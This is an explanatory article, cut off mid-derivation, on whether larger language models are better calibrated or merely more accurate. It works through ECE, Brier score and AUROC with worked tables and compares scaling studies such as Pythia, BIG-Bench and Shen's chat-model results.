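# Whether larger language models are better calibrated or only more accurate

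## Calibration, accuracy and the question about scale

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to assign probabilities to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A user can get from it both an answer to a question and a number for how likely that answer is to be right, called the model's confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of success, whereas accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A weak model can be well calibrated if it gives low confidence to its many doubtful answers, and high accuracy does not guarantee good calibration.

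Researchers have often reported that larger models are better calibrated. But larger models also get more answers right, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that the usual calibration scores tend to improve with accuracy even when confidence does not change. A model can therefore score better because its confidence is better calibrated or only because it makes fewer mistakes.

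### From ten questions to a score

Suppose a model answers ten questions with 70% confidence in each answer. If it is calibrated, about seven answers should be right. If only five are right, it was overconfident by 20 percentage points, and if nine are right, it was underconfident by 20. Even when the model is calibrated, a user can't tell from the confidence scores which seven answers are right. Ten answers are also weak evidence of calibration, since a perfectly calibrated model would get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time. Evaluators therefore use hundreds or thousands of questions, and they must account for confidence that varies from answer to answer.

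The most common score for this purpose is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *B* the number of bins and *n<sub>b</sub>* the number of answers in bin *b*. The worked example below uses 100 invented answers in three bins.

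| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Above 0.8 | 50 | 0.90 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.09, where 0 would be perfect. The choice of bins affects the result. Merging all three into one would give a mean confidence of 0.76 and an accuracy of 0.69, for an ECE of 0.07. The ECE would be lower because the slight underconfidence in the lowest bin would cancel part of the overconfidence in the other two.

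That difference of 0.07, mean confidence minus accuracy, is the model's overconfidence. A negative value means underconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) took the measure from psychology in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Across their question sets, eleven models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by nine percentage points.

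The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. If each answer in the table has its bin's mean confidence, the score is 0.210. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe how a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. The same approach does not bring the Brier score towards zero. In the example, a confidence of 0.69 on all 100 answers reduces the ECE to 0, but the Brier score rises slightly to 0.214.

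If a model gives every answer the same confidence, that confidence can't help identify the wrong ones. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually reported as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation; the AUROC in the table is 0.64. Real models can have a low ECE and still have an AUROC near 0.5. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.068 and an AUROC of 0.509 for Google's Gemma 3 12B on ARC-Challenge, a test of grade-school science, so the model's confidence was about right on average but nearly useless for finding its errors.

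### Where the confidence number comes from

A language model does not come with one official confidence. Evaluators read it in four main ways.

For multiple-choice questions, evaluators can use the answer-token probability. The prompt labels the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the evaluator reads off the probability that the model assigns to the letter it chooses. The letters matter because a model that has to write out its answer can split its probability between "Washington" and longer names for the same man, as *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) explains.

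The same paper introduced P(True), a method for open questions. The model first answers freely. The evaluator then shows it the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and takes the probability the model assigns to "True".

Verbalized confidence is even simpler, since researchers just prompt the model to write down its confidence as a number. Shen, for example, asks for an option letter followed by an integer, then divides the integer by 100 to get a probability. This works through any text interface, including those of commercial models that do not reveal their token probabilities.

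Sampling agreement, also called self-consistency, doesn't need these probabilities either. The evaluator asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's output, and uses the share of answers that agree as the measure of confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) draws 50 responses per question and groups those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If 35 of the 50 give Paris as the answer, the confidence is 70%.

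The methods can give very different results for the same model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models, each in two versions, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For one version of Gemma 3 27B, the ECE was 0.04 with P(True) and 0.52 with written percentages. Part of that gap probably comes from the study's design. The researchers asked for confidence in each of the four options in turn, only one of which is correct, so a model that always wrote "90%" would have an ECE of 0.65.

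When a model rates only its own answer, confidence it writes as a number can be better calibrated than confidence measured in other ways. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on trivia questions and found an ECE of 0.068 for verbalized confidence, against 0.140 for sampling agreement and 0.164 for a version of P(True). A trend with model size under one method is therefore weak evidence about the others.

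Results also depend on whether the model is a base model or a chat model. A base model is trained only to predict text. Further training, often through reinforcement learning, turns it into a chat model that can follow instructions and converse. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that earn a high reward. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) described the base version of GPT-4 as highly calibrated on part of MMLU and the version after further training as markedly worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern in all six of their models. In Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, accuracy rose from 67.7% in the base version to 73.0% in the chat version, while the ECE of its answer-token probabilities rose from 0.04 to 0.24. Training that raises accuracy can therefore worsen calibration if it also raises confidence.

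Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose a base model puts 70% on answers that are right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from those answers would reduce its prediction error, which its training minimizes, so training should remove the mismatch wherever the correction is easy to learn. Training for reward does not favor this correction. The explanation is partly proven and partly conjectured, but it fits their experiments. Under sampling agreement, nearly all base models that answered directly, without step-by-step reasoning, were well calibrated, including models with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A larger model therefore has little room to improve its calibration in that setting.

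### Three readings of the claim

The claim that calibration improves with model size is best known from a report by Kadavath and colleagues. A comparison of two OpenAI models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam shows why the claim is attractive. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. When the older GPT-3.5 gave answers a similar probability, only 55% were right. The paper describes this as a sign that calibration may increase with scale. But GPT-4 is also much more accurate, scoring 86.4% on MMLU against 70.0% for GPT-3.5, and the comparison does not show what the improvement consists of.

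In a hypothetical example, a small model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. A large model answers the same 50 and 30 more correctly, and both get the remaining 20 wrong. The small model assigns a confidence of 0.90 to its right answers and 0.80 to its wrong ones. The table shows three ways the large model's confidence might compare, with each confidence level in its own bin.

| | Confidence on the 50 both get right | On the 30 only the large model gets right | On the 20 both get wrong | ECE | Brier score |
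|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.450 | 0.325 |
| Large model, confidence unchanged | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.145 |
| Large model, surer of its new right answers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 0.136 |
| Large model, also less sure of its errors | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.140 | 0.026 |

On the first reading, the improvement in calibration is arithmetic. The large model has the same confidence as the small one on every question, but more of its answers are right, so the ECE drops from 0.45 to 0.15. Shen found something close to this in eleven chat models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. Within the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 33.7% for the smallest model to 91.8% for the largest, and ECE fell from 0.50 to 0.02. Shen attributes this fall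 to accuracy rising towards a fixed level of confidence. That may not be the whole explanation, because AUROC in the same family also rose, from 0.52 to 0.66.

Under **Reading 2**, the large model is rightly more confident on the 30 questions it newly gets right, but just as confident as the small model on the 20 it still gets wrong. Its confidence is more informative than under the arithmetic reading, but its ECE is worse (0.24 instead of 0.15) because the 30 right answers have moved to a higher bin, where they no longer offset the 20 errors.

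Under **reading 3**, the large model judges its reliability better even when it has no advantage in accuracy or when difficulty is equal. Its confidence falls to 0.30 on the 20 questions that both models get wrong. The ECE of 0.14 is almost the same as under the arithmetic reading, so ECE alone cannot distinguish a model with unchanged confidence from one whose confidence is lower when it is wrong. The Brier score does distinguish these two, but it hardly separates unchanged confidence from higher confidence in newly correct answers. To find out whether larger models are better at judging their reliability, researchers have to hold accuracy or difficulty fixed, for instance by looking only at questions that both models get wrong, as Yang and colleagues do.

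The distinction matters because people give larger models harder work. Under the arithmetic reading, the large model in the example has a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.80, so it is overconfident by five points. If it is given questions that it answers correctly only half the time, and its mean confidence stays at 0.85, it is overconfident by 35 points, as the small model was on the original questions. Being surer of newly learned answers would not help much, because the model would still be highly confident in its wrong answers. Its good calibration score on easy questions is a useful guide to hard ones only if its confidence falls on questions it is likely to get wrong.

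In Shen's results, Qwen2.5 7B had an accuracy of 87.9% and an ECE of 0.043 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, its accuracy fell to 69.2% and its ECE rose to 0.211. The much smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B had almost the same ECE on ARC-Challenge, 0.210, at an accuracy of 66.5%. Other pairs with similar accuracy had less similar ECEs. The 14-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.129 on TruthfulQA at 78.5% accuracy, clearly better than the 3-billion-parameter model's 0.229 on ARC-Challenge at 75.0%. TruthfulQA also differs from a science test in more than difficulty, since its wrong options are meant to mislead.

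Shen used the science questions to choose confidence thresholds meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers to 20%, then applied those thresholds to TruthfulQA. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold accepted 96% of the answers, and about half of those were wrong.

The same model can thus look well or badly calibrated depending on the questions. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were poorly calibrated on datasets where their accuracy was low and better calibrated on others. Michael and colleagues likewise found the greatest overconfidence on difficult tests and underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Base models may behave differently. Kadavath and colleagues, who worked mainly with base models and answer-token probabilities, saw no noticeable correlation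 between accuracy and calibration across tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests.

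## Studies that track calibration error as models grow

The most direct way to test whether larger models are better calibrated is to give models of several sizes the same questions and compare their calibration errors. In the first well-known comparison of this kind, Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that ResNet, a large image classifier, was more accurate than LeNet, a small one from the 1990s, but worse calibrated. Among language models, the larger ones have mostly been better calibrated, with some exceptions.

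When a paper reports both accuracy and ECE, readers can also get a rough idea of how confidence changed. A model's mean confidence is at most its accuracy plus its ECE. It equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin, so a model with an accuracy of 0.70 and an ECE of 0.20 would then have a mean confidence of 0.90. If some bins are underconfident, mean confidence is lower.

### The first results for language models

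Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 language model further trained on question answering. On a group of multiple-choice tests, going from 3 to 11 billion parameters raised accuracy from 76.9% to 81.6% and lowered ECE from 0.095 to 0.067. On a harder test, the same increase raised accuracy from 43.7% to 47.9% and lowered ECE from 0.222 to 0.175. The researchers suggested that a small dataset had limited the image networks, whereas language models train on so much text that a larger one can use its extra capacity well.

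Their ECE covers the probabilities of all the answer options, while the usual version covers only the chosen option's probability. If a model always put all its probability on a single option, this ECE would be proportional to its error rate. On the harder test the error rate fell by 7% but ECE fell by 21%, so the larger model's probabilities were probably also less extreme.

Jiang and colleagues next gave the models extra training meant to improve calibration, then applied temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor fitted on labelled questions. The scaling removed the larger model's advantage on the harder test, where the smaller model then had the lower ECE, 0.075 against 0.098. On the other tests, the larger model kept a small lead, 0.036 against 0.049.

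The same paper reports results for two other language models that went through the same question-answering training, BART with 0.4 billion parameters and GPT-2 large with 0.7 billion. BART reached an accuracy of 66.2% and an ECE of 0.166, while GPT-2 large reached 41.4% and 0.243. The smaller model was both more accurate and better calibrated, although the two models also differ in design and training data.

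Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, studied BERT, an older type of language model that researchers train further to classify texts. Their models ranged from 4 million to 110 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The table compares the smallest with the largest. In the last two rows, the test data came from a different dataset than the training data.

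| Task | Accuracy, smallest | Accuracy, largest | ECE, smallest | ECE, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 82.1% | 89.3% | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Inference, mixed genres (MNLI) | 69.7% | 84.0% | 0.036 | 0.047 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 69.4% | 80.8% | 0.023 | 0.043 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 80.0% | 90.6% | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 84.2% | 89.5% | 0.031 | 0.015 |
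| Matching tweets (TwitterPPDB) | 84.6% | 88.8% | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| Trained on SNLI, tested on MNLI | 47.7% | 69.9% | 0.196 | 0.073 |
| Trained on QQP, tested on TwitterPPDB | 86.0% | 87.4% | 0.089 | 0.076 |

On familiar data, the smallest model was less accurate on all six tasks but had the lower ECE on four of them. Some of these differences are slight, and the grammar test had only 532 sentences. The clearest case is the film reviews, where ECE rose at each of the four steps in size while accuracy also rose, as in the image networks. After temperature scaling, the two models each had the lower ECE on three tasks.

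On unfamiliar data, the largest model had a lower ECE than the smallest in both comparisons, but its higher accuracy could account for this. If a model is overconfident throughout, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its mean confidence. In the last row of the table, this sum is 0.948 for the smallest model and 0.949 for the largest, so if both were overconfident throughout, almost all of the difference in ECE would have come from accuracy. In the row above, the sum rises from 0.67 to 0.77, which suggests that the largest model was more confident, but that its accuracy rose by more than its confidence did.

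Dan and Roth could also reverse the order by training with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence by setting the target probability for the right category to 0.9 instead of 1. On the transfer from SNLI to MNLI, the smallest model then had an ECE of 0.037 against 0.050 for the largest, although its accuracy was almost 15 points lower.

### The BIG-Bench trend

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench. They left out smaller models because these did poorly on many of the tests. They measured calibration from answer-token probabilities and found that it improved with size in almost all cases. It also improved with size when the models judged whether a proposed answer was true or false, though on this task even the largest model was overconfident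 when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

The models were better calibrated when they could answer with a letter than in BIG-Bench's default format, which requires them to write out the option. Putting five solved examples in the prompt improved calibration further. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely.

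Kadavath and colleagues considered whether accuracy explains the better calibration of larger models. They acknowledged that accuracy also rises with size, but saw no obvious causal connection between accuracy and calibration. Their evidence was the lack of correlation across tasks mentioned earlier, in a plot of ECE against accuracy with one point for each BIG-Bench task.

That plot is good evidence against the simplest arithmetic account. If a model had the same confidence on every task, it would be far more overconfident on hard tasks than on easy ones, and its ECE would rise as accuracy fell. The plot shows no such pattern, which suggests that confidence was lower on harder tasks. But the plot compares tasks rather than models, so it can't rule out accuracy as the reason the 52-billion-parameter model has a lower ECE than the 800-million-parameter one. That would require comparing the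 two models at equal accuracy. In the researchers' "none of the above" experiment, accuracy and calibration also got worse together, although the unfamiliar option could have caused both.

### Small models with low error, large models with high error

The trend has exceptions even when researchers read confidence from token probabilities. In *LITCAB*, Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) compared open models on questions that require a written answer. They measured a model's confidence as the geometric mean of its answer's token probabilities and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answer was right. The smallest model, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), had a lower ECE than LLaMA-30B on four of the five tasks given to both.

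The paper gives accuracy only for the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence, so accuracy over all answers was probably lower than in this table.

| Task | Accuracy on most confident half, GPT2-XL | Accuracy on most confident half, LLaMA-30B | ECE, GPT2-XL | ECE, LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 6.2% | 46.6% | 0.045 | 0.169 |
| SciQ | 25.8% | 87.4% | 0.059 | 0.107 |
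| TriviaQA | 10.0% | 46.2% | 0.063 | 0.052 |
| TruthfulQA | 18.6% | 43.3% | 0.041 | 0.110 |
| WikiQA | 9.9% | 26.4% | 0.063 | 0.142 |

Liu and colleagues report that GPT2-XL was rarely overconfident about its wrong answers. In that sense, it was well calibrated without being accurate. But the task also made good calibration easy. GPT2-XL got nearly everything wrong on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, so low confidence in every answer was enough for a good score. Its Brier score there was 0.055, against 0.192 for LLaMA-30B (lower is better). A model that is right 6% of the time and always gives a confidence of 6% would score 0.056 without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

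Kadavath and colleagues had the same problem when their models judged their own programs. The Brier score did not improve with model size, because small models wrote programs that almost always failed, and those failures were easy to predict. Low accuracy can therefore improve a calibration score or harm it, depending on how confidence compares with accuracy.

GPT2-XL and LLaMA also come from different developers and had different training data, so comparing them is weak evidence about the effect of size. Within the LLaMA family, the average ECE on the three tasks with short answers fell from 0.136 at 7 billion parameters to 0.124 at 13 billion and 0.109 at 30 billion. But on Natural Questions alone, the largest model had the highest ECE of the three. On WikiQA, which calls for full sentences, ECE rose at each step, from 0.108 to 0.142. Liu and colleagues concluded that the benefit of scale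 may not extend to longer answers. However, they ran the 30-billion-parameter model, but not the smaller two, in a compressed form with less precise numbers, which complicates the comparison.

*On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2023) contains a further exception. They trained models on English questions about a passage of text, then tested them in English and other languages. They write that calibration improves with size, but their results for XLM-R, one of the two model families compared, show the opposite. On XQuAD, a test in 12 languages, accuracy rose from 54.9% for the smaller XLM-R to 56.0% for the larger, while ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.216. On TyDiQA, a test in nine languages, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 56.9% and ECE rose from 0.148 to 0.203.

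Higher accuracy alone cannot make an overconfident model more overconfident, so the larger XLM-R must also have had higher confidence. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, their mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. That sum rises from 0.67 to 0.78 on XQuAD and from 0.65 to 0.77 on TyDiQA, so mean confidence would have risen by 10 to 12 points, more than accuracy did on either test.

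### When accuracy stays the same

ECE can fall because a model's confidence changes or because its accuracy does, so the most useful studies show which one changed. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a case in which accuracy hardly changed. They used Pythia, a series of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain the result.

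Zhu and colleagues gave the models three tasks. The first was to predict the next token at a random point in ordinary text, which is what base models are trained to do. ECE was below 0.1 at every size, and the smallest model was almost as well calibrated as the largest. The second was to complete factual statements from Wikipedia by predicting the first token of a name or other entity. Accuracy and calibration both clearly improved with size on this task, so the result does not separate the two.

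The third task was MMLU, with five solved examples in the prompt. All eight models did only slightly better than guessing, but ECE fell with each increase in model size. As the models grew, their confidence became lower and less spread out. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the larger models might be more aware of their own limits.

The arithmetic reading cannot explain this result, because confidence fell towards accuracy, which did not rise. Suppose a small model and a large one are both 26% accurate, with mean confidences of 0.45 and 0.30 respectively. If both are overconfident at every confidence level, ECE falls from 0.19 for the small model to 0.04 for the large one.

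The finding is good evidence that size can lower unjustified confidence, but not that it helps a model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that spreads its probability almost evenly over them has a confidence of about 0.25 in every answer. If its accuracy is also at chance, its ECE is near zero. A model could therefore lower its ECE by becoming less certain about everything, without getting better at recognizing which questions it can answer.

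The same study also followed one Pythia model, with 1.4 billion parameters, through its training. On MMLU, accuracy barely grew while ECE kept falling, except for a rise at the last checkpoint. More training on the same text thus had much the same effect as more parameters. On ordinary text, however, ECE settled at a low level early on while accuracy continued to grow.

When Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other model families, ECE fell steadily with model size in LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5, but not in the original LLaMA. They took the irregular LLaMA results as a sign that other factors can interfere with the trend.

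### When confidence stays high

Shen found nearly the reverse of the MMLU result in eleven chat models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Across both tests, ECE fell in 15 of the 16 steps from one model size to the next within a family, and accuracy rose in all 16. But the median stated confidence was never below 0.80, even in models that were right only a quarter of the time.

The table of Qwen2.5 results on ARC-Challenge includes ECE before and after Platt scaling, a correction that Shen fitted on 200 labelled questions and tested on 1,271 others.

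| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE as stated | ECE after Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.091 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.015 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so the smallest model's mean confidence was at most 0.834 and the largest model's was at least 0.895. That rise of at least six points would have increased the smallest model's ECE if accuracy had stayed the same, but accuracy rose by 58 points, so ECE fell.

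ECE falls with each increase in model size except the step from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, where it rises slightly even though accuracy rises by 8.5 points. The sum of accuracy and ECE goes from 0.875 to 0.979, which suggests that mean confidence rises by about 10 points. Shen describes the median confidences as "nearly constant", but a rise of that size in the mean would be enough to cancel the effect of the accuracy gain on ECE.

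Shen also had three of the models answer the TruthfulQA questions again with different wording, to check whether the prompt caused the high confidence. Their median confidence was still between 0.90 and 0.95, while their accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%.

If the calibration gap between small and large models comes mostly from a confidence level that matches one's accuracy better than the other's, a simple adjustment should remove most of it. Platt scaling takes the log-odds of the stated confidence (the logarithm of the ratio between the chances of being right and wrong), multiplies them by one fitted number and adds another. Temperature scaling only multiplies, so it cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below 50%, and it cannot fully correct a model that states 90% and is right a quarter of the time. For the smallest Gemma 3 model on ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling reduced ECE from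 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

After Platt scaling, ECE no longer followed model size. The smallest Qwen2.5 model had an ECE of 0.022, lower than the largest model's 0.033, even though it answered only about 34% of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC close to 0.5, so it held almost no information about which answers were right. Platt scaling could do little more than move all its confidence scores close to its overall accuracy.

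Platt scaling cannot change AUROC if it preserves the order of a model's stated confidences, as it did for every model in the study. The increase in AUROC from 0.522 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.655 for the largest therefore remains after recalibration. The increase is modest, and the largest model's AUROC is based on only about 104 errors.

The other families did not show the same rise in AUROC on ARC-Challenge. In Llama, accuracy rose from 26.4% to 75.8%, while AUROC rose only from 0.531 to 0.538. In Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 25.5% to 89.2%, while AUROC fell slightly from 0.516 to 0.509. On TruthfulQA, however, Gemma 3's AUROC rose from 0.489 to 0.640. Accuracy rose in every case, but larger models were better at separating right from wrong answers only in some families and on some tests.

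### Why both findings can be right

Zhu and colleagues found that confidence fell while accuracy did not change. In Shen's study, accuracy rose and confidence stayed high. These results are compatible because they concern different models, kinds of confidence and tasks.

Pythia models are base models, and Zhu and colleagues measured their confidence from token probabilities. Training a base model directly penalizes putting probability on the wrong tokens, so a larger model may learn to spread its probability more evenly across the answer letters when it has no good reason to prefer one. Shen's models are chat models that write their confidence as a number. A chat model may write "90" because such numbers are common in confident replies, whatever probability it gives to the answer.

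Further training can also change how confident a model is. When Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, its calibration generally got worse while its accuracy stayed roughly the same. The effect depended on the training data and method. On MMLU, some versions were better calibrated than the original model after the first pass through the data, but their calibration later got worse too.

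The tasks differ just as much. All the Pythia models scored near chance on MMLU, so accuracy could not explain any differences in their calibration. In Shen's study, accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from about 25% to more than 90%, so a confidence of around 0.9 was bound to be closest to the actual accuracy of the most accurate models.

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) measured three kinds of confidence in the same seven models as they decided whether students' science answers met a given criterion. Three of the models had 4 to 20 billion parameters and four had 70 to 120 billion. The measures were verbalized confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, sampling agreement over five attempts, and the probability of the tokens for "yes" or "no". The table averages the results over three sets of student answers. Its mean confidence column is the sum of accuracy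 and ECE, which is an upper limit on the actual mean confidence.

| Confidence measure | Accuracy, small → large | ECE, small → large | Mean confidence (at most), small → large | AUROC, small → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 72.4% → 75.3% | 0.197 → 0.142 | 0.92 → 0.90 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| Sampling agreement | 71.9% → 75.5% | 0.240 → 0.222 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.57 → 0.55 |
| Answer-token probability | 73.0% → 75.2% | 0.226 → 0.242 | 0.96 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.64 |

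Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues concluded that scale raised accuracy more than calibration. The accuracy gains were indeed more consistent. Large models were more accurate on all three datasets, whichever measure the researchers used, whereas changes in ECE were mixed. But for verbalized confidence, the calibration gain was larger, with average ECE falling by 5.5 points and accuracy rising by only 2.9. Higher accuracy at an unchanged level of confidence would explain only about half of that drop in ECE.

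The gain also varied by dataset. The ECE of verbalized confidence fell from 0.208 to 0.121 on SciEntsBank but only from 0.162 to 0.150 on RiceChem, a drop smaller than the typical width of the study's 95% confidence intervals.

With confidence measured by token probabilities, the large models were more accurate but worse calibrated on average, most likely because their confidence was already close to 1 and had risen faster than their accuracy. Their AUROC still improved, meaning that their confidence better separated correct grading decisions from incorrect ones. With confidence measured by agreement between samples, the large models' ECE improved slightly but their AUROC got worse. Nearly 90% of the votes were unanimous, so this measure could hardly distinguish one decision from another.

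These results also qualify the contrast between Shen's findings and those of Zhu and colleagues. Verbalized confidence can change as models grow, and token probabilities do not always fall. Five of the seven graders were larger than any of Shen's models, and all seven, unlike Pythia, had been trained further after learning to predict text.

### Other things that change with size

Models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too. Pythia comes closest to a controlled experiment because its models share their training text. The graders come from several developers, and some reason at length before they answer. Parameter counts can also be misleading, since two of the large graders are versions of Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

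Accuracy is the hardest of these differences to remove, because larger models are built mainly to be more accurate. On most tests, no small model is as accurate as the large one, so a plot of ECE against size cannot show how well calibrated the two would be at the same accuracy. Pythia's results on MMLU avoid this problem only because none of the models could do the task, and calibration on guesses may not reliably predict calibration on questions that a model can sometimes answer.

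Reporting accuracy beside ECE helps, but two averages can hide very different behavior on individual questions. In Dan and Roth's test on tweets, the smallest and largest models probably had the same mean confidence, about 0.95. The largest model may have had the same confidence as the smallest on every pair of tweets, or it may have been more confident where it was right and less confident where it was wrong, with the changes cancelling out. To tell these cases apart, researchers need each model's confidence on each question and a record of which answers were right.

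## How accuracy enters the calibration scores

When a model gets more answers right at the same confidence, its ECE and Brier score both change. The change is easiest to calculate for a model that gives every answer the same confidence.

### The same confidence for every answer

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of *q*, and a share *a* of its answers are right. All the answers fall into one bin with a mean confidence of *q* and an accuracy of *a*, so the ECE is just the distance between the two:

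$$\mathrm{ECE} = |a - q|$$

For the Brier score, each right answer contributes (1 − *q*)² and each wrong answer contributes *q*². Weighting these by their shares gives

$$\mathrm{Brier} = a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2 = q^2 + a(1-2q)$$

Yang and colleagues start from these formulas. The table applies them to four models that all give every answer a confidence of 0.9.

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
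| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.410 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.106 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

Over the first three rows, ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.02 while confidence stays at 0.9. Each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers ECE by 0.01 until accuracy reaches 90%. Beyond that, the model is underconfident, and further gains in accuracy raise ECE. Shen's chat models, whose stated confidence was high at every size, come fairly close to this simple case.

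The Brier score keeps falling in the last row because it also rewards accuracy directly. For a model with only one confidence level, the formula splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = (a-q)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The first part of the Brier score is the squared calibration gap, and the second depends only on accuracy. At 88% accuracy, the first part is 0.0004 and the second is 0.1056, so almost none of the score comes from miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model with one confidence level would have a Brier score of 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. A lower Brier score is therefore weak evidence of better calibration when the models differ in accuracy.

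Higher accuracy does not always improve the Brier score. At a confidence of 0.5, the score is 0.25 whatever the accuracy. Below 0.5, the score gets worse as accuracy rises, because right answers are further from the stated confidence than wrong ones. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.1 has a Brier score of 0.05 if 5% of its answers are right, and 0.25 if 30% are. This is how GPT2-XL could have a better Brier score than LLaMA-30B on a test where GPT2-XL got nearly everything wrong.

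### Different confidence for right and wrong answers

Real models vary their confidence, and are usually somewhat more confident in their right answers. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to this case by assuming that two models differ only in how many answers they get right. The distribution of confidence on right answers is the same for both models, and so is the distribution on wrong answers.

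Let μ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>1</sub>² be the mean and variance of confidence on right answers, and μ<sub>0</sub> and σ<sub>0</sub>² the mean and variance on wrong ones. The average squared error is then σ<sub>1</sub>² + (1 − μ<sub>1</sub>)² for a right answer and σ<sub>0</sub>² + μ<sub>0</sub>² for a wrong one. Neither depends on accuracy, which only sets how much weight each gets:

$$\mathrm{Brier}(a) = (\sigma_0^2 + \mu_0^2) + a\,\bigl[\sigma_1^2 + (1-\mu_1)^2 - \sigma_0^2 - \mu_0^2\bigr]$$

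The first of their two propositions is that the Brier score is a linear function of accuracy. The score falls as accuracy rises if right answers have a smaller squared error than wrong ones, which is normal for a model that is confident in most of its answers.

The second proposition concerns ECE and needs a further condition, that the model is overconfident in every bin that contains answers. All the gaps then have the same sign, so ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. Mean confidence is *a*μ<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *a*)μ<sub>0</sub>, and subtracting *a* gives

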